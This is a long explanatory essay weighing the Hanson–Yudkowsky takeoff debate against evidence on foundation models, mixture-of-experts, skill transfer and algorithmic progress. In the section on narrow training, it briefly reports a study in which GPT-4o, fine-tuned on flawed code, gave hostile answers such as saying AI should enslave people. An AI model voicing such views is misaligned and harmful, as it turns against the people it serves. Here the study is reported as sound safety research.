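Model size is the best candidate for a single cause that raises many scores together. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's side, because engineers can improve a wide range of skills by making a model larger, without working on each skill. But every AI company already knows that larger models tend to do better, so this knowledge is unlikely to put one project far ahead. Cost stops most companies from building a larger model.

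## Has AI been built as one general system or as many specialised ones?

In 2018 most AI products did a single job, such as recognising faces, translating text or recommending films, and engineers usually trained a separate model for each. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected companies to keep building AI largely this way even after it became far more capable than people.

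### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a system that does a limited task with limited time and resources. For example, a translation service turns a page of French into English and then stops. It may need broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it has no goal beyond translating that page.

A collection of services can still be general, because some of its services can develop new ones. If no existing service can do what a customer wants, a development service can train a new model or combine existing ones. General intelligence belongs to the whole collection. Drexler expected high-level services to rely on narrower ones, so that the structure would be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

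He also distinguished learning from doing. A brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form new memories would still be brilliant at solving problems. People rarely lose the ability to learn while keeping their other skills, but AI companies routinely train a model and then release a copy that no longer changes. They can also pool experience from many copies. If a thousand self-driving cars each drive for an hour, the manufacturer can train the next version on a thousand hours of driving, and every car can download it.

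On this view, an AI that helps to design other AIs doesn't have to improve itself, just as a car doesn't. Drexler accepted that AI might speed up AI research enormously. But he described this research as a set of loosely connected jobs, such as designing chips and testing training methods, that separate services could do, so he saw no natural role for Yudkowsky's single program that rewrites itself.

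Drexler's case against one big system depended on transfer, meaning how far learning one task helps with another. At the time, AI systems had trouble carrying skills over even between similar video games. He therefore asked why anyone would expect a large advantage from training a single system to hold witty conversations and drive a car. He thought a car would do better to consult components that had learned elsewhere. Children rarely chase balls into the road but often chase them around playgrounds, so a component that had learned about children on playgrounds could help the car. (The example also supports the other side, since it shows that good driving depends on knowledge from outside driving.)

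### Four reactions to the proposal

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the proposal in a post also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. He thought recent AI had shown that end-to-end training, in which one network learns everything from the raw input to the final output, works better than a structure that people design. It had already done so in computer vision and language. Shah expected services to arrive first because they needed less computing power, but he expected a single general system to beat them at most tasks once someone could build one.

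In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing the post, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how a service for understanding ideas would pass that impression to a service for writing essays. Ngo accepted that a powerful AI might have modules, but he doubted that a system would be competitive if people had to specify or even understand them.

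Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services needed similar faculties, combining the services would probably be more efficient. Choosing and coordinating services for each new task would also require a system with a broad understanding of the world.

In *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), Peter McCluskey was more sympathetic. He noted that modules normally make software easier to develop but seem to matter less in machine learning, where systems often relearn from scratch what they could delegate. As a test, he proposed that a self-driving car should contain more than ten independently trained modules if Drexler was right about modularity, and fewer than ten if he was wrong.

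Hanson complained in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that the critics ignored what economists know about the size of firms. Firms tend to make something themselves when the work has to be coordinated closely with their main decisions or is hard to write a contract for, and otherwise they do better to buy it. This is why, contrary to what Marx expected, most industries haven't ended up with one giant monopoly. Hanson thought people made a similar mistake about software when they assumed that a very large system could have little internal structure, since even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had plenty of it.

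His comparison turns a vague dispute about the nature of intelligence into a question about costs. But the costs that keep firms small are much lower for a company with a trained model. A firm that enters a new line of business has to hire and manage people, while a company with a trained model can often use the same model to offer another service.

### General models took over

Companies soon moved towards foundation models, which they train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks instead of starting from scratch for each one. In 2020 GPT-3 could translate, summarise and answer questions when given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

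In 2023 the financial company Bloomberg took a more specialised approach, training its own language model on text that was about half financial. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared it with GPT-4, a general model. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 percent and Bloomberg's model 43 percent. GPT-4 had no such advantage at picking out the names of companies and people. It had also almost certainly used far more computing power, so the comparison doesn't show that general training works better with the same amount of computing power. It does show that a general model can outperform a specialised one on some tasks in the specialised model's own field.

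A programming contest tested Shah's claim more directly. OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with a system that followed a hand-designed procedure, generating thousands of programs for each problem, grouping similar ones and selecting 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to a newer general model, o3, which scored 396 without the procedure, enough for a gold medal. o3 had learned to write simple, slow programs to check the answers of its faster ones. It was also a stronger model in other ways, so dropping the procedure wasn't what raised the score, but o3 no longer needed it.

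The answer to McCluskey's test has changed. Around 2021 Tesla said its driver-assistance software used 48 neural networks, well over ten, though many shared a common base and so weren't fully independent. In 2024 the company replaced its software for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips, which Tesla says removed more than 300,000 lines of code. Drexler's prediction fits the older software much better than the newer version.

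Specialised systems are still used where the task or the data is unusual. Examples include AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and the best chess programs. But for jobs that depend on language, Shah's prediction did much better than Drexler's. In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, and that language models had shown how one general technology could provide many of those services. He added that companies still adapt these models to particular jobs with extra training and instructions.

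### The first task costs a thousand times the second

Foundation models also change the order in which tasks become worth automating. If a company had to spend $1 trillion to automate each task from scratch, it would automate the most valuable tasks first and get to the others slowly, if at all.

Suppose instead that the company can build a general system for $999 billion and adapt it to each task for another $1 billion. Automating the first task still costs $1 trillion, but automating the next costs $1 billion, a thousand times less.

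| Tasks automated | Separate systems | One general system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 2 | $2 trillion | $1.001 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

If automating each task is worth $20 billion, nobody would build a separate system for each one. But the general system pays for itself once it can do 53 such tasks, and after that each further task brings in 20 times what it costs. The company would go from automating nothing to automating almost every task it could adapt the system to. This is an extreme form of task lumpiness, and it produces a sudden change even if the system took thousands of small inventions to build.

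Real models have improved more gradually, because generality comes by degrees. GPT-2 could do a little, GPT-3 more and GPT-4 still more, and companies earned money from weak models while they built stronger ones. The speed of takeoff depends on how much more investment it takes to get from a model that can do a few valuable jobs to one that can do nearly all of them. If that takes 100,000 times as much computing power for training, and companies multiply that power by 4.5 each year, closing the gap takes nearly eight years.

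The example also doesn't establish which company, if any, would get ahead. Several companies might each spend the $999 billion and finish within months of each other. Hanson's argument against a local takeoff was about the lumpiness of innovation, so he could be wrong about how broad the best systems are and still be right about lumpiness.

### Experts that aren't specialists

A general model might still contain many specialists. Many recent language models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which sounds like Drexler's services inside a single network. Many of the model's layers, or stages of processing, contain several small networks called experts, and a router picks only a few of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word).

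The main purpose is to save computing power. Mixtral, a late-2023 model from the French company Mistral, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from a year later, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion, or 5.5 percent. Drexler noted this advantage in 2019, citing work in which the method made a model 100 to 1,000 times larger with little extra computation.

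Mixtral's experts seem to specialise more by the form of a text than by its subject. To look for experts in particular subjects, its developers recorded which experts the router selected for different kinds of text. The selections were almost the same for biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers from other fields, and only slightly different for a collection of mathematics problems. But the router often sent the indentation at the start of lines of code to the same expert.

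Some other models divide the work partly by subject. "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models" (2024) describes a model that chooses 8 of 64 small experts at each layer, and reports that some experts handled far more computer code or scientific papers than chance would predict. So training can produce specialists by subject, at least when there are many small experts to choose from, but it doesn't always do so, and a model can be very capable without them.

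DeepSeek's engineers tried to separate common knowledge from specialised knowledge by adding a shared expert that processes every token. In a small test model with one shared expert and 63 ordinary ones, they switched off the shared expert and had the router pick an extra ordinary one to keep the amount of computation the same. The ordinary experts couldn't replace what the shared one had learned, and the model's prediction error rose from 1.81 to 2.41. On the usual scale, this means the model gave the correct next token about 45 percent less probability.

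Some experts matter far more than others. In 2025 Zunhai Su and colleagues found that removing just three of the 6,144 experts in an Alibaba model made it produce repetitive nonsense. These three small networks seem to keep the model's internal signals in a workable range, so the result isn't evidence that they contain most of its intelligence. But it shows that the number of labelled parts in a model is a poor guide to how many parts an engineer can change separately.

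### Are skills learned one at a time?

Engineers choose the number of experts in advance, but a network might also divide its knowledge into pieces that nobody designed. In 2023 Eric Michaud and three colleagues suggested that networks learn many separate skills, which they called quanta. In their model, a network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it first learns the quanta that are useful most often.

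"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" proposes an explanation for why language models improve so smoothly as they get larger. It assumes that the kth most useful skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a small positive number. If a model has learned only the first n skills, its remaining error comes from adding up the shares of all the later ones, and is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

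If α is 0.1, doubling the number of skills multiplies the remaining error by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, a drop of only 7 percent. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many skills. Each skill may appear suddenly, but there are so many that the overall improvement looks smooth. This theory fits Hanson's view well, because intelligence would consist of a great many pieces, and after the first few, no single one would make much difference.

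Michaud and colleagues tested this on an artificial problem with hundreds of small tasks, some much more common than others. Networks learned each task abruptly, one after another, while the total error fell smoothly. But they had built the separate tasks into the problem, so the result shows only that the theory could work. In real language models, they found groups of predictions that seemed to depend on the same skill, such as continuing a numerical sequence. Some predictions improved suddenly as models got larger, while others improved gradually, perhaps because they needed several skills at once.

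Later work by Michaud and two other colleagues suggests that the skills are less independent. In 2025 they studied artificial tasks in which advanced skills depended on simpler ones. Networks trained on the whole range of tasks sometimes learned an advanced skill much faster than networks trained on that skill alone, because they could build up to it through the simpler tasks. A company that wanted only the advanced skill might therefore have to train a broad model first. This is a reason to build foundation models even if intelligence has no general mechanism, as long as skills build on each other.

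They also tried to isolate a single skill by removing the parts of a larger network it didn't need. They couldn't do this cleanly, because skills often weren't confined to a particular set of components. A network may therefore learn many skills one at a time without storing each in its own module.

### Shared circuits and a common workspace

In 2025 a team at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku produces the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same internal features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, and separate features then produced a word in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high as in a smaller model. If that trend is general, larger models have more parts and also share more of them.

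The team found a mixture of general and specialised mechanisms in arithmetic too. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the answer and another to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Some of the features for last digits were also active in text that wasn't obviously about addition, such as a journal reference in which the model had to work out the year from the volume number. A narrow circuit can therefore help with many tasks, as Thomson's theory of overlapping parts would suggest. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these may have been the easier ones to explain.

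Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues showed 18 language models ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, much as Woolgar and colleagues had done with volunteers in a brain scanner. They then identified the units that responded more to the sentences. Switching these units off badly damaged the models' language ability, while switching off the same number of random units didn't. The researchers found similar networks for reasoning and for understanding other people in some models but not in others, so language models aren't all organised in the same way, even though their designs are similar.

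The strongest evidence for a common system comes from Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The idea of a global workspace comes from research on consciousness. Most brain activity, such as adjusting posture, happens automatically. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe and control a small part of it, and use that part to reason deliberately.

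*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for something similar in Claude. The tool measures how strongly a pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This picks out the concepts that the model is ready to put into words. The researchers argue that these concepts form a small, privileged set that the model can report and use flexibly, while most of its processing happens outside it. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache place this set in a band of layers in the middle of the model.

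A workspace like this would count as one of Yudkowsky's "major systems", since a great many tasks would pass through it. It would also leave room for Hanson's view, because the automatic processing around it could consist of thousands of specialised circuits. Those circuits could share their results through the workspace without it doing much of the processing itself. In that case, a better workspace would help only if poor communication between circuits had been limiting the model. To find out, engineers would have to improve the workspace while leaving the circuits alone, and then measure how many abilities improved. The tool also finds concepts through their effect on words, so it could miss shared machinery that has little to do with the words the model might produce.

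### Does practice at mathematics help with anything else?

Working-memory training gave people little improvement at other kinds of task. Companies now train AI models in a comparable way, using reinforcement learning. They give the models huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems and reward correct answers. Researchers can check whether this also improves abilities that the models didn't practise.

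In 2025 Tian Xie and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 5,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The training included no mathematics, yet the model's score rose by 38 percent on one set of American mathematics competition problems and by 125 percent on a harder set. Models of this size start with very few correct answers on the harder set, so a few more produce a large percentage increase.

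The type of exercise a model trains on can matter more than the subject. Andrew Zhao and colleagues found that learning to write code through reinforcement learning had raised several models' mathematics scores by an average of only 0.65 points. They then trained two models to reason about programs, for example by predicting a short program's output or finding an input that would produce a given output. Mathematics scores rose by 10.9 points in one model and 15.2 in the other. Working through a program step by step seems to have more in common with mathematics than the usual coding exercises do.

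Training a model in one subject helps it more in some other subjects than in others. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues assembled 92,000 problems in six areas and trained models on different combinations. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science when they practised other areas. They improved much less at logic puzzles, simulations and questions about tables unless they practised those areas specifically. The researchers attributed this to the models' original training, which had already included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any practice at reasoning helped the models use it.

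An experiment by Rulin Shao and colleagues supports this explanation. When they rewarded a model at random, its score on a mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers. Random rewards often failed with models from other companies. A model can't learn mathematics from random rewards, so the training must mostly have encouraged it to use methods it already had. Some of the apparent transfer between skills probably has the same cause.

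The training method also affects whether gains in one subject carry over to others. Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models given extra training in reasoning and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. The team then trained copies of one model only on mathematics. Copies that learned by reinforcement also got better at other subjects, while copies that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities.

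Narrow training can change a model's general character. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to code, it gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. If the model's coding ability were in an isolated module, this training shouldn't have affected its answers on other subjects.

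These results are closer to Yudkowsky's expectations than to Hanson's, because practice at one skill sometimes improves quite different ones. But the improvements are uneven and seem to depend on broad knowledge the model already has. Most of the experiments used small models that anyone can download. Companies rarely publish comparable experiments on their largest models, so it's hard to know how much transfer occurs in those.

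### General models in specialised roles

Companies now often combine several models into one product, as Drexler expected. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasoned for longer. Many systems also use ordinary software for jobs that language models do badly or expensively, such as searching the web, running code and doing long calculations.

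Some products divide a job among several agents, which are models that can take a series of actions. In 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent made a plan and gave parts of it to other agents that searched at the same time. It scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on the company's own test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on another test the number of tokens explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from using more tokens.

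Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 arrangements of agents later that year. On a financial analysis task that agents could easily split up, a team with a coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depended on the previous one, every team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Ngo had predicted this when he argued that many complex tasks don't separate easily. It also fits Hanson's economics, since splitting up work helps only when the pieces need little coordination.

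Ngo was right about the coordinator too. The lead agent in Anthropic's tool was the company's most capable general model at the time, not a narrow scheduling service. The helpers were also general models, with narrower instructions. Drexler's structure of high-level and low-level services has therefore partly come true, but the services often share one underlying model. Improving that model can improve them all at once, which wouldn't happen if engineers trained each service separately.

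Drexler's separation of learning from doing has held up better. Companies still train a model centrally and release copies whose parameters don't change as people use them. But Shah warned in 2019 that a system with access to an external memory could learn while it worked. Many agents can now save notes and read them later, so they can avoid repeating a mistake without any change to their parameters.

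## Does AI progress come from a few large advances or many small ones?

The success of foundation models doesn't settle whether AI progress comes from a few large advances or many small ones, because a general model can be the product of thousands of small inventions. It is also possible for a collection of narrow tools to depend on a single large advance.

In a 2018 blog post, Hanson argued that people who expect one AI project to leap ahead must think AI research is unusually lumpy, meaning that it depends more than other research on a few large advances. He thought many small improvements usually supply most of the value, and that this had so far been true of computer science and AI. He accepted a few exceptions in other fields, such as nuclear weapons.

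Even in an ordinary field, some advances are far larger than others. Hanson had guessed in the 2008 debate that insights follow something like a power law, with many of narrow scope and a few of wide scope. But under a power law, most of the total value can lie in either the small advances or the large ones. It depends on how quickly advances become rarer as they get bigger, as in these two imaginary fields:

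| Value of each advance | Number in field A | Total value in A | Number in field B | Total value in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 125 | 125 |
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 25 | 250 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

In field A, advances that are ten times as large are 20 times as rare, and the largest one supplies 7 percent of the total value. In field B, advances that are ten times as large are only five times as rare, and the largest one supplies 53 percent. The largest advance is the same size in both fields, so nobody could tell the fields apart from that advance alone. Hanson expects AI to resemble field A.

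### A test with citations

Yudkowsky asked on a podcast what could change Hanson's mind, short of the world ending. Hanson replied by proposing a test based on citations. Larger advances tend to attract more citations, so the more a field's progress comes from a few large advances, the more its citations should be concentrated in a few papers.

Papers in some fields are cited much more than papers in others, but the distribution of citations is nearly the same in most fields once you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Suppose papers average 10 citations in one field and 40 in another. The share of papers with more than 50 citations in the first field will be about the same as the share with more than 200 in the second.

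If progress in machine learning is unusually lumpy, meaning that more of it comes from a few large advances, then a few papers should get a larger share of the citations than in other fields. Hanson thought there was already enough data to check this, even if the field had become lumpy only in the previous five years. He didn't expect its citations to be much more concentrated than those of most other fields.

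He soon pointed out a weakness in this evidence. Citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. For example, one field might have five advances worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another might have five worth 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The best advance provides a third of the progress in the first field and 90 percent in the second. If rank alone determines citations, the two fields will have identical citation curves.

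Hanson thought this would be a surprising coincidence and wanted clear evidence that fields differ so much in lumpiness. That is a fair request, but his test can't provide the evidence if citations follow rank. Researchers also cite datasets and software they use for convenience, so a heavily cited paper may not have improved any system much. Hanson suggested that data on patent values might be more relevant.

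### Sudden jumps in the history of technology

Measuring performance directly avoids the problem with citations. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for inventions that might have caused sudden jumps, collected performance data from before and after them, and calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each new record came. Suppose the record was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 has made 100 years of progress in five, so it is 95 years early.

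The researchers counted an advance as a discontinuity if it came more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend, and as a large one if it came more than a hundred years ahead. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to count as robust. In 38 trends they found 88 discontinuities, but only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in a trend. Since the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, the figure for technology in general is probably lower.

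Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events, which range from an Egyptian pyramid to a superconductor. Several of them had causes that could also apply to AI:

- **A new physical principle.** Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. Early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. They drew on a kind of energy that nobody had used before, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 money.
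- **A threshold.** Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but none could fly across the Atlantic without stopping. When one finally could, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Years of gradual improvement in speed appeared in the record all at once.
- **A narrow measure.** The first transatlantic telegraph, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, which had taken more than a week by ship, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

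A sudden jump in performance is weakest as evidence of lumpy innovation when there is a threshold, because many small, complementary inventions can together cross it. One reader of Hanson's post made a similar point about the atomic bomb. Many of the improvements that led to it did nothing by themselves to increase the largest possible nuclear explosion, but together they took it from zero to about 22 kilotons.

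AI Impacts found no discontinuities in its two AI cases, chess and image recognition. The ratings of the best chess programs rose between 1984 and 2018 without a jump equal to more than ten years of progress. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the boom in deep learning, did not count as a discontinuity in image recognition, but the researchers had only two years of earlier competition results to compare it with, which is hardly enough to establish a trend. In 2013, Grace had also surveyed progress in algorithms, including those for chess, Go and physics simulations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes her conclusion that improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth over a period of years.

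### What AlphaGo Zero proved

In October 2017, Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The original AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, and used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both and learned only by playing against itself. In each position, the program used the network's suggestions to search through possible continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network had suggested. The network then learned to suggest those moves, which improved later searches. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than any human player.

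Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side. The new program was simpler than the old one and played better. It discarded everything people had learned about Go over the centuries, although Hanson had expected such accumulated knowledge to prevent sudden gains. It also improved extremely fast without redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise by itself, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn to play it well.

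Hanson replied that one big advance in AI shouldn't much change our estimate of how often advances of each size occur, just as one big earthquake shouldn't much change our estimate for earthquakes. He added that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

Two large advances in a row would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view than one, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose AI researchers make 500 notable advances in a decade, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of being as big as AlphaGo Zero if Hanson is right, or a 1 in 50 chance if Yudkowsky is right. At least one advance of that size is then 92 percent likely on Hanson's view and almost certain on Yudkowsky's, so seeing one barely helps us decide between them. But the chance of two in a row at some point in the decade is about 1 percent on Hanson's view and 18 percent on Yudkowsky's.

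Hanson's argument works well against the claim about lumpiness, but less well against the claim that a simple design can replace a great deal of human knowledge, since one example is enough to show that this is possible. It is uncertain how far this extends beyond Go, where the program has the exact rules and can determine the winner of every game. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II was first trained to imitate human players, and language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Training on mathematics problems with automatic checks is closer to AlphaGo Zero's method, but the models that benefit from it have already been trained on textbooks.

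### How fast do algorithms improve?

Language models are more relevant to general ability than Go is, and researchers have measured their progress in more detail. They usually define a gain in algorithmic efficiency as the reduction in computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. If a new method needs a third as much computation for the same result, the gain is 3×.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of roughly 3× to 4× a year. Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at about 9× a year among models with the best algorithms of their time, with estimates from 3× to 40×. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects several more and gives its author's best guess of 10×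 a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Over five years, a gain of 3× a year compounds to 243×, and a gain of 10× a year to 100,000×.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary partly because companies rarely reveal how much computing power they used. The models trained with the most computing power also often have the best algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate. Simple comparisons of individual models can also be very misleading. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after the similarly capable Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training computation. If algorithms improved that much every month, they would become 5^12, or about 244 million, times more efficient in a year.

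You can't tell from a yearly rate how many advances produced it. A gain of 3× could come from one discovery or from a hundred small changes that each save about 1 percent. But the higher estimates are hard to explain either way, because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have broadly similar designs. At 10× a year, GPT-2 would have needed about a million times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3 to reach the same level.

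### One big change that grew with the computers

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes had made algorithms for language models more efficient. They started from an earlier estimate that efficiency had increased 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, replaced its improved components with older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed.

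Most of the changes gave a gain of less than 2×. When the researchers combined all the improvements they tested, including the move from an older type of network to the modern one, the total gain was 7.9×. The individual gains multiply to 21.7×, so some of the improvements must overlap. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, such as better data, the total for small models stayed below 100×.

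The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The transformer, the design that replaced them, can look back at all the earlier words directly. For both types, the part of the prediction error that training can remove falls as a power of the computation, C. If it falls as C^(−a) for LSTMs and C^(−b) for transformers, the amount of extra computation an LSTM needs to keep up grows in proportion to:

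C^(b/a − 1)

If b is 1.3 times a, for example, the transformer's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computation. A 10× advantage in a small model becomes 640× after six such increases, even if no one invents anything new.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how both designs improved in small models and extended the trends to the amount of computation that leading models used in 2023. Because gains multiply, it's easier to compare them as numbers of doublings:

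| Change | Estimated gain in 2023 | Doublings | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |

The second change followed a 2022 discovery at DeepMind that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Together, the three rows give a gain of about 3,360×, which leaves a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000× total unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data or many small innovations might account for it.

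On these figures, AI progress looks much more like field B than field A. But the transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the 352× figure assumes that the trends hold over several further tenfold increases in computation. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Epoch AI finds the explanation plausible but doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues more confidently that algorithmic progress has favoured large models. It concludes that even a leap in algorithm quality might bring limited benefits until developers have enough computing power to use the new algorithms.

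Scale also makes it hard to say how fast algorithms are improving now. If developers train the same kind of transformer with more computation every year, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to grow by about 63 percent a year on Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, but its advantage over a slightly simpler transformer stays at 2×. Someone could therefore measure rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody develops a new algorithm.

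People can also disagree about whether the transformer was one advance. Its central mechanism, attention, dates from 2014, and the 2017 design combined it with other recent ideas for making deep networks trainable. In 2011, Hanson repeated a saying among older AI researchers that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones. The transformer fits that description, but it seems to have been worth far more than the other rearrangements.

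### Better data and many refinements

Gundlach and colleagues didn't vary the text their models learned from, and data may matter more than design. Patel and Han measured the two effects separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose a publicly known model design and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. The newest text gave a 12× gain, while the newest model design gave 3.7×.

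The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, engineers used copies of the whole web and trained separate programs to pick the most useful pages. This seems to support the importance of both what Hanson calls content and gradual improvement, since the gains came from many rounds of collecting and filtering.

This experiment also has limits, because Patel and Han tested their models mostly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions in English, which favor some kinds of text over others. They also suspect that careful selection matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. On their yearly figures, using the newest text and the newest design together gave a gain of about 15×, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12× and 3.7× would give 44×. As in the other experiment, combining the separate gains this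 way would exaggerate the total.

The designs they compared contained many refinements to how models keep track of word order, keep their internal signals stable and adjust their parameters. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) mentions later ones, including DeepSeek's memory-saving form of attention and Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters during training. Millidge argues that data drove most of the earlier progress, but he thought design changes were starting to contribute more than they had between 2022 and 2024.

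Patel and Han warn against concluding that such refinements hardly matter. Many of them exist to prevent problems in very large models, where signals can grow out of control, memory can run out, and training can become impossibly slow. These refinements mainly let developers use ten or a hundred times more computing power, a benefit that experiments on small models can't detect.

Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a large single advance. Epoch AI reports an estimate that early ones improved results on some mathematics and science tests about as much as ten times more training computation would. That equals about two years of progress at 3× a year. AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a discontinuity, which would take ten years of progress at once, or a gain of 59,049× at that rate. A smaller jump could still matter a great deal to a company's rivals. However, reasoning models also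 use much more computation to answer each question.

The idea behind them was fairly simple, but it needed a good model to start from. Reinforcement learning can only reward correct answers that the model produces. If a model has a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem and makes 64 attempts, it has about a 6 percent chance of producing a correct answer to learn from. With a 10 percent chance per attempt, it's almost certain to succeed at least once. Millidge thinks the breakthrough was partly due to data, which had made ordinary models good enough for this training to work. If he is right, years of small improvements made one larger step possible.

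### Who predicted better in 2008?

Hanson and Yudkowsky also made claims in their debate, between 2008 and 2011, that we can now compare with what happened:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc's database of hand-written facts a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky |
| Would brain emulation or programmed AI come first? | Emulation, by a small margin | AI | Yudkowsky |
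| How much would computing power matter? | A great deal | Much less than algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI designs become standard enough to share improvements? | Yes | Probably not for a long time | Hanson |
| Would AI need the knowledge people had built up? | Yes | Much less, with the right architecture | Hanson on language, Yudkowsky on Go |

The result on computing power is probably the most important for takeoff. In 2008, Yudkowsky estimated that an ordinary desktop computer could run a mind about as capable as a human's, and that perhaps even a desktop from 1996 could. In 2011, Hanson said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously. This is a good description of AlexNet, which combined mostly familiar ideas with graphics chips that could train a much larger network.

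Yudkowsky can reply that he was describing what was possible, and that researchers needed so much hardware only because they hadn't found better algorithms. Nobody can rule that out. A related defence is that researchers in 2008 would have made rapid progress with today's algorithms. But a good desktop computer of the time could perform very roughly 10^17 operations in a month, which is close to the scale of Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. At that scale, they found that a decade of new algorithms improved efficiency by less than 100×, so researchers in 2008 would have gained much less from the transformer than we have.

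Hanson was only partly right about sharing between AI systems. Almost all leading models now use some version of the transformer, and an improvement for text often works for images or speech too. Yudkowsky had expected different designs to make such sharing difficult. But he also doubted that AI systems could easily trade what they had learned, and the evidence on that is mixed. Engineers can connect a language model to an image model, or train one model on another's answers. They can't simply average the parameters of two models that began training separately, and companies still train most major models from scratch.

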